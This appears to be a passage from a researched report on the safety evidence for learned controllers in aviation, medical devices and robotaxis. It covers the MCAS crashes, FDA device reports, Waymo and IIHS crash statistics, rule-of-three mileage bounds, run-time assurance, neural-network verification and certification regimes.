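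The Indonesian investigators blamed more than the software. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reported that they listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. This design fault was simple to fix. Air101 (2019) reported that a revised MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally act only once. The sensors differed by far more on both fatal flights, so the revised version would not have activated.

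These crashes matter for learned controllers because MCAS did what its designers specified but worked against what its operators wanted. It effectively assumed that the sensor was right, so when the sensor was wrong, it kept correcting a problem the aircraft did not have. Pilots could override MCAS, unlike an Airbus hard limit, but they had to do so repeatedly or work out under pressure which system to switch off. Such an override gives pilots much less control than it appears to.

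The software also made no use of the crew's corrections, though each time they raised the nose was evidence that the sensor might be wrong. Suppose the odds are initially 10 to 1 that a high reading is real, and that pilots counter a mistaken push three times as often as a correct one. If each correction counts as independent evidence, then after three of them the odds are 27 to 10 that the reading is wrong. This is a crude version of Russell's idea that a machine should learn what people want from their behaviour. But pilots can also be wrong. In 2009 the crew of an Air France Airbus held its nose up through a real stall until it hit the Atlantic. A controller should therefore respond to persistent opposition by checking its other sensors, which MCAS did not do, rather than by assuming that the pilot is right.

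### Wrong shocks and insulin doses

Implanted defibrillators can fail in much the same way as MCAS. A defibrillator monitors the heart's lower chambers for a dangerously fast rhythm and shocks the heart to stop it. A harmless fast rhythm from the upper chambers can trigger a painful shock if the device misclassifies it as dangerous. Electrical noise from a broken lead wire can also trigger a shock, because the device counts one spike every 150 milliseconds as 400 heartbeats a minute. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads because they could fracture and cause wrong shocks. Those shocks came from damaged leads and detection rules that engineers had written, and no learned software was involved.

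An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. If the sensor reads too high, the system may give too much insulin, which can cause fatally low blood sugar. Most commercial systems calculate the dose with formulas that engineers designed, although some adjust the numbers in those formulas to the patient's recent needs. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care had to correct a phone app that kept restarting and could drain the battery of the paired insulin pump. The fault was again in ordinary software and didn't involve a learned component.

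### Surgical navigation: learned software present, cause unknown

The clearest medical case with a learned component is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations but does not act on its own. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after the change. The agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harmful events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

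Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but the risk may not have increased. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once the system carried an AI label.

Most reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Acclarent described the learned software as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating a path between two points that the surgeon chose. A fault in tracking the instruments could give a wrong location even if that software worked perfectly. But the update may have affected the tracking, as Waymo's new predictions affected an older feature.

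Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Integra LifeSciences, which now owns it, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because court orders keep some records secret. The public evidence shows that TruDi contained learned software, but not that the software caused an injury.

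The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors using the company's AccuRhythm AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed the reports and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Medtronic acknowledges in its own literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so the one confirmed miss may have come from an error in what the AI had learned, but the company has not publicly established this.

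### Why device reports could miss a death

No published investigation appears to have traced a death to a learned flight controller or a learned pacing controller. The X-15's controller contributed to its pilot's death, but it adjusted its gain by a rule that engineers had written, and MCAS did not adapt. The absence of deaths traced to learned controllers is weak evidence that they are safe, because hardly any are in use.

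In medicine, a death could also go unrecognised. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. About 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That figure does not measure how often software was at fault, since a nurse who sees a wrong reading may be unable to tell what produced it. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that they cannot establish blame by themselves, and that several may describe one incident. Its list of AI devices is also incomplete, so a search based on it would miss some products.

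Some failures leave little to report, such as when a learned filter discards a true alarm. If a patient with severe heart disease dies at home, the disease is a plausible explanation, and the family may bury the patient before anyone reads the implant's memory. Lawsuits sometimes reveal facts that reports omit, but US law protects the makers of some approved devices from many such suits.

A simple calculation shows how little an empty record might mean. Suppose 50,000 people use a learned insulin controller for two years and it causes one death for every 100,000 years of use. The expected number of deaths is one. If investigators correctly identify one such death in ten, the chance that their records show none is

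$$e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

or 90%. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real for any device whose failures look like the illness it treats.

Recall counts are easier to interpret. Reuters cited a research letter from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices the FDA had authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some makers are bringing AI devices to market before finding their faults. But the counts don't show that the learned part was at fault, because a maker can recall an AI device over a cable or a battery.

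### Three kinds of record

Cars provide the most evidence about learned software because they use the most of it, but the companies hold the records, as in the Cruise case.

Aviation has far fewer learned parts but much better investigations. After the X-15 accident, search parties searched the desert for two weeks to find the film from the cockpit camera. In the MAX accidents, flight recorders captured each stabiliser movement and each attempt by the pilots to reverse it, and government investigators from several countries examined the recordings. An airliner crash involving a learned controller would probably get the same attention, although a recording of what the network did might not explain why.

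A fatal error by a learning system may be easiest to miss in medicine. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, and much of what it knows about their failures comes from brief reports that don't include how often people used the device safely. Its capacity to examine these devices has also shrunk. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the agency's main unit for testing medical AI were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled since the cuts.

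## How much driving proves safety, and what fleet records show

A robotaxi company can count the miles its cars drive without incident, whereas a hospital reporting a faulty implant usually doesn't know how many others work properly. The company can use that count to calculate how low a failure rate its record supports. A few million miles can provide good evidence about ordinary injuries, but assessing the risk of death takes hundreds of millions, because American drivers cover about 90 million miles for each person killed.

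### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ were $3/n$, this chance would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. Statisticians therefore treat $3/n$ as the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

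Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a fleet would need

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At the 2024 death rate of 1.20, the figure would be 250 million miles.

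A death along the way raises the requirement. After one death, the upper bound is $m/n$, where $m$ is the expected number of deaths at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of seeing one or none:

$$e^{-m}(1+m)=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; m\approx4.74$$

With two deaths, the equation gains another term and becomes $e^{-m}(1+m+m^2/2)=0.05$, which gives $m$ of about 6.30. The required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

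The blog post *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) applied this method to an early claim by Tesla. The company had reported one death in about 130 million miles on Autopilot and compared this with a national average of one in 94 million. But one death in 130 million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 27 million. To show that Autopilot matched the average, Tesla would have needed 446 million miles with only one death.

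A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail such a test, since it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Smaller improvements are even harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

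Those billions apply only to cars that are slightly better than human drivers, though people often quote them for all driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock also used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raised this objection to their estimates and to similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, their formula gives 78 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million. With exact probabilities, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths has an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and could pass a total of 578 million around the end of 2027.

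### A billion flight hours

Designers of airliner systems usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, concluded that no practical amount of testing could confirm a target on the order of one failure per billion flight hours. Its own example was stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Service records can't confirm the target either. Airbus's flawed angle-of-attack algorithm flew for more than 28 million hours with one known accident of its kind. Even 28 million hours without an accident would support only a claim that the rate is below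 about one per 9 million hours, which is more than 100 times the target rate.

Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

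A developer might instead have separate teams write three programs and use the majority output. If each program failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same recordings seem at least as likely to share mistakes.

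### Why new software weakens an old record

The rule of three assumes that $p$ stays the same for all $n$ miles, but a new software release can change it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, treats each release as an abrupt change in risk. Human drivers, as a population, change slowly enough for an insurer to rely on last year's claims.

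On the strictest view, the count of miles restarts with every software release. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, a release that stayed in use for two months would drive about 33 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 9 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate.

That view is too strict, because successive releases share most of their code and go through the same company's tests. A long record is some evidence that the company knows how to produce a safe release, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of releases, not miles. If a company had issued 50 releases without introducing a dangerous fault, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6% on the chance that the next release introduces one, which isn't very reassuring for software that goes into thousands of cars.

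*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that new sensors and new cities weaken the record in the same way. Jang's pricing model gives some idea of how much. It estimates a city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own record, with weight $Z$, and the experience of the other cities, with weight $1-Z$. In the four cities where Waymo had driven a combined 116 million miles, $Z$ was still only between 0.12 and 0.46, so each city's own record carried less than half the weight.

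### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes how many fewer crashes they had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. Dividing one by the other recovers the counts. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 94.8%. The expected number was therefore $55/0.948\approx58$, and Waymo's cars had the remaining three. The same arithmetic, together with Waymo's own tally by crash type, gives the other rows:

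| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | −82% |

A count of three is so small that chance could have changed it considerably. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person touched a moving or waiting Waymo, whoever was at fault.

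Waymo's cars had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, against an expected 241. That difference accounts for nearly two thirds of all the airbag crashes avoided. In an earlier peer-reviewed paper, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo divided crashes into eleven types and also found the largest reduction at intersections. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 57 to 34.

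The expected numbers depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records the crashes of its own cars, so the second rate is the right comparison. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

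About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so the researchers raise the human injury rate. Without that correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. The researchers don't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

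Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so they have no occupants to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured somebody, but 44% did when the robotaxi had a passenger. Raising Waymo's injury count in the same proportion gives about 285, which is 59% below the benchmark even without correcting for unreported human crashes. The calculation is crude because the two sets of crashes don't match exactly, but empty driving can't account for the whole gap. It can't explain the airbag figure either, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

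Other gaps in the benchmark are harder to fill. Human crash rates rise late at night, but the mileage data don't include the time of day. A fleet that drove a larger or smaller share of its miles at night than human drivers in the same area would therefore be compared with the wrong crash rate.

The total also mixes old software with new. In its first 71 million miles, Waymo's fleet had 34 airbag crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million, it had about 46, or 0.23 per million. Better software may explain the drop, but the mix of cities also changed, and Waymo sometimes revises its methods.

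### Which human driver?

Whether a system is "safer than a human" depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman (2024) noted in a set of slides that alcohol or other impairment is involved in 28% of US road deaths and speeding in 26%. A 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old, and death rates per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between states.

If drunk drivers drove 2% of all miles and were involved in 28% of deaths, excluding them from the benchmark would lower its death rate by about 27%. A fleet with 82% fewer injuries than average would still beat a benchmark lowered by that much, though not every possible benchmark. Attentive, experienced drivers in new cars have a far lower crash rate than average, but that rate can't be calculated properly because nobody records how many miles they drive.

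Insurance claims provide a partial answer for cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, which other people bring when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. These were reductions of 88% and 92%. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment, so Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to having newer vehicles.

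The second study is much stronger than the first. The first found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, which by the rule of three meant a rate below about 0.8 per million. The human rate in the later study was about one per million, so the record behind the headline that Waymo had "completely eliminated" injury claims only just separated it from ordinary drivers. The second study found two claims in 25.3 million miles, which supports a reduction of at least 70%. Claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, but they are imperfect because injured people can blame the wrong party or settle without claiming.

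### An independent count

Waymo was involved in all of these studies. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of crashes that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. For example, they usually excluded a crash that scraped a bumper, but kept any crash that set off an airbag.

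That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and stricter or more lenient researchers would have kept a different number of crashes. But the agreement on injuries is good evidence that the lower rate isn't a product of Waymo's benchmark.

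Teoh and his co-authors also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often. The second result counts against a common suspicion that driverless cars avoid hitting others but brake so oddly that others hit them. Evidently, not every system brakes as hesitantly as Autoware did in the Michigan simulator.

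The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

The IIHS figure for San Francisco is hard to reconcile with Waymo's report of 90% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and it covers an earlier period. Waymo's result also depends on its benchmark for human drivers. Its cars had nearly the same rate of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) as in Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The larger reduction in San Francisco therefore comes entirely from the higher human benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggested that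 the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than other forces do, human drivers there look safer than they are.

### What the mileage supports about deaths

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, just short of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show that they match the 2013 death rate. But at least two people had died in crashes involving the cars by the end of 2025. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe died after running into the back of a Waymo and then being hit by a second car.

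Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it lists only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it counts were fatal. The list might be missing a few, since Waymo leaves a crash unclassified until it obtains the police report and doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car.

With two deaths, the upper bound is $6.30/271.3$ million, or about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. With three, it is 2.9. Both bounds are more than twice the national average, so the mileage can't establish that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. It doesn't suggest that they are involved in more, either, since average American driving would have produced about three deaths over that distance. The national average is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo says that it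 hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical result on deaths.

Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would make Waymo look safer relative to human drivers, unless the human figure left them out too. The human average includes people killed at a red light by a speeding driver.

Indirect evidence is more favourable: Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers, so they probably caused fewer deaths too. This assumes that their remaining serious crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. A fault that rarely caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did would break that assumption. Freeways are the obvious place to look for such a fault because of the speeds, but Waymo's comparison excludes them. It would have left out the drives into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 even if they had ended in a crash.

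### Tesla and the other fleets

No comparable figures exist for other companies. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. IIHS also counted crashes that a driver would have reported to the police, and found 50 involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, and at first kept an employee in the front passenger seat. Miles with such a monitor can't simply be added to miles without one, because a monitor can improve the record by stopping the car before a collision. Uber's experience in Tempe shows that a monitor may also contribute very little. Without separate mileage figures for the two kinds of operation, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer than Waymo's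 or than human drivers.

IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to make companies report their mileage every month for each location. IIHS also complained that companies could black out entire crash descriptions, and that a quarter of the separate incidents it had examined did not belong in the comparison because they happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. The share of driverless crashes that involved only one vehicle was 19% to 56% of the share among human drivers, depending on how severe a crash had to be to count. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front, whereas human drivers are in each position equally often. These proportions can't show which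 fleet crashes more, because a company could reduce its share of single-vehicle crashes just by having more crashes of every other kind.

Jang also found that some entries in the federal data can mislead analysts. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered "remote", so an analyst who selects "none" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies. Towing is a poor measure of how bad a crash was, because companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle was towed in 159.

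### What an average hides

A fleet can be much safer than people overall and much worse than people at one thing. Suppose some situation accounts for 0.1% of the injuries that human drivers cause, and a fleet is 50 times as dangerous as they are in that situation but 82% safer everywhere else. Its overall injury rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

$$0.999\times0.18+0.001\times50\approx0.23$$

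The fleet still has 77% fewer injuries than human drivers. Few people reading a safety report would notice the drop from 82%, but a child who meets one of its cars in that situation is in far more danger than before.

Waymo's trouble with school buses may be of this kind. The crash record is even less informative about it than the example suggests, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injuries or airbag deployments. Streetsblog made the same criticism of the IIHS study, which also leaves out robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or park in bicycle lanes.

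Millions of human drivers make their errors mostly independently, whereas cars in a fleet share the same faults. If human driving caused 50 deaths a year on average, a year with none would be practically impossible, so the danger would show in the record. Suppose instead that each software release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that will kill 100 people before anyone finds and corrects it. Over 50 releases, the expected number of deaths is again 50. But the chance that no release contains the fault is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, so the company would more likely than not have a perfect record, even though its expected number of deaths was as high as that of the human drivers.

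The statistical intervals around Waymo's results don't account for this possibility. They are calculated as if crashes were independent, so more miles always mean more certainty. But when every car shares a fault, a thousand cars driving in the same conditions are closer to one test than to a thousand. None of the cities in Waymo's record gets much snow, so another 271 million miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles would narrow the intervals but provide no evidence about how the cars brake on snow.

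## What regulators accept as proof before a learning system is used

Regulators must decide whether to approve a new system before anyone has millions of miles of experience with it. They accept a combination of evidence, because neither tests nor proofs are enough alone. No practical amount of testing can establish a very low failure rate, and a proof needs a requirement written as mathematics, which nobody has managed for recognising a child in a camera image. Developers therefore prove what they can about the simplest parts, test the rest, document how they built the system and monitor it in use.

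Code coverage, a check that aviation has long relied on, also doesn't work for learned software. Engineers who test conventional flight software must show that their tests exercised all of the code. If a rule applies only below 1,000 feet and no test goes that low, coverage will be less than 100%. But a neural network performs essentially the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

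### Freezing the model

Regulators generally start by requiring a frozen model, so that the version in use is the one that was tested. As in aviation, each retrained version of a car's safety software needs to be validated again, according to a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

To freeze a network, developers stop training it on powerful computers and convert it to run on a small one in the vehicle, often by rounding its weights. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects them to show that the conversion did not degrade the network's behaviour. A frozen network can still become less accurate as roads, sensors or patients change.

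### A simple backup

Engineers can't prove much about a large network, but they can use run-time assurance to limit the harm it can do. The learned controller operates as long as a much simpler backup program could still bring the machine to safety. Just before that stops being possible, another program switches control to the backup. Only the backup and the switching program need a proof.

Suppose a learned planner is driving a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary object, and the backup simply brakes. Ten times a second, a monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the car in time. It assumes that the planner will accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, and that the car will keep accelerating for another 0.4 seconds while the brakes take effect. With $\tau=0.5$ seconds for the whole delay, acceleration $a=3$ and braking $b=6$ m/s², the car needs

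$$d=v\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}=7.5+0.4+22.7\approx 31\text{ metres}$$

If the gap is longer than that, the monitor leaves the planner in control for another tenth of a second. Otherwise, the backup system applies the brakes. The car will stop in time because the gap at the previous check was long enough to allow for the extra tenth of a second. This holds whatever the planner does, regardless of how many weights it has or which examples it learned from.

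Like any proof about braking, this one depends on the sensors and the tyres. The car needs about 53 metres to stop on packed snow, but if an engineer uses that figure all year, the car will brake too early on dry roads. The monitor also can't treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, because the car could then hardly drive in traffic. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it will cover at least 14 metres before it stops, so the necessary gap falls to about 17 metres. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a rule of this kind in 2017.

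The monitor also needs its own way to measure the gap, such as a separate radar, so that it doesn't miss what the planner misses. A separate sensor also produces false alarms, and false alarms led Uber to suppress emergency braking.

Engineers can check the mathematics of such backups by computer. *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018) describes KeYmaera X, a tool that André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University built to analyse a control program together with the physics of the machine it controls. The correctness of its proofs depends on about 2,000 lines of its own code, compared with 66,000 in the previous version. Platzer acknowledged that the simplicity that makes a system predictable conflicts with the flexibility people want from AI. A backup avoids some of that conflict by keeping the simple part separate.

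A person is seldom a suitable backup for a machine that has to act quickly. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for specialists in medical regulation, gives the example of a robot trained by machine learning to perform eye surgery, where it may be safer to take the surgeon out of immediate control and review the robot's results afterwards.

### Proof about a small network

Engineers can prove properties of a network itself if it is small enough. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too big for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. The networks' output is either "no conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. But a network that imitates the table well on average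 may still give dangerous advice in some situations.

Katz and colleagues (2017) built a tool called Reluplex to search for such cases. Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible patterns, about $2\times10^{90}$. Reluplex ruled out large groups of patterns together and checked a unit's on and off cases separately only when it had to.

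The researchers proved, for instance, that within stated ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked never advise "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network's output broke a required rule. Some checks took many hours, and a few ran out of time.

ACAS Xu suited this method unusually well. Each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down what it should do. A driving network receives millions of pixels, and nobody can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Newer tools can verify some image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that small changes to one image won't change the output. The largest driving models have far more weights, and in the worst case the computation needed for verification grows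 exponentially with the number of units.

A proof may also fail to describe the software that runs. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can make a network misbehave on inputs for which it had been verified as safe, because the verifier's arithmetic did not match that of the computer running the network.

### The safety case

Someone still has to judge whether these partial results together show that the system is safe enough. Developers present their reasoning in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of new UN rules, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that a robotaxi will not hit stationary objects on dry city streets, then divides it into smaller claims and supports each one. Track tests might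 support the braking figure of 6 m/s², a proof might support the rule for switching to the backup, and recorded drives might support the range of the sensors. If all the recordings come from daytime, a reviewer can see that the developer has no evidence about the sensors at night.

Several industry standards guide this work. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, ISO 21448 covers harm caused by systems in which nothing has broken, and UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Autoware tests at Mcity, criticize such standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions and neglecting how it behaves among other road users. They want independent testers to examine that behaviour because companies disclose little about their own tests.

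### Aviation: low stakes first

Aviation regulators grade software by the harm its failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained by supervised learning before they enter service, and none at Levels A or B, which rules out learned software for the most critical flight controls.

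EASA calls its main requirement learning assurance. An applicant must show that its data represent the operating domain, record how it produced each version of the model, and test the model on independent data. The applicant must also give a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. Such a bound is difficult to give because learning theory's guarantees require impractically many examples. EASA (2026) also asks how an operator will notice if the model gets worse in service, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

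These are still mostly guidelines. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance in June 2026. In the meantime, it can approve early applications under conditions written for each project.

The FAA started with individual projects instead of general rules. In one early case, Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. A wrong recommendation would do little harm, so the software was classified as Level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed with Collins on what evidence would show compliance. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger system. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant.

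Regulators and companies are also writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will cover only Levels C and D at first. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible for it, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The FAA objects that the draft emphasises how developers build a network more than what the finished network does. It wants measurements such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The objection has some merit, because the same careful process can produce networks that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their image classifiers. But measurements of a finished network miss anything the testers did not think to try, so a regulator needs evidence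 about both the process and the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to confidently certify uses such as autonomous flight control.

### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The FDA clears most AI devices on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Pacemakers and other high-risk devices need premarket approval, which is stricter and usually requires clinical data. This approval can also protect their makers from some lawsuits. In both cases, FDA staff mainly review evidence that the maker supplies.

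A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission to the FDA. This is a heavy burden for developers whose software would benefit from retraining every few months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a range of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan for modifying a device into three parts. For a heart monitor with a trained filter that discards false alarms, the plan first describes the intended modifications, such as retraining the filter on new recordings to catch more of those alarms. A modification protocol then specifies where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the filter, what tests the result must pass, and how updates will reach users. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change,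 including how the changes might affect one another. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. Using the filter to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

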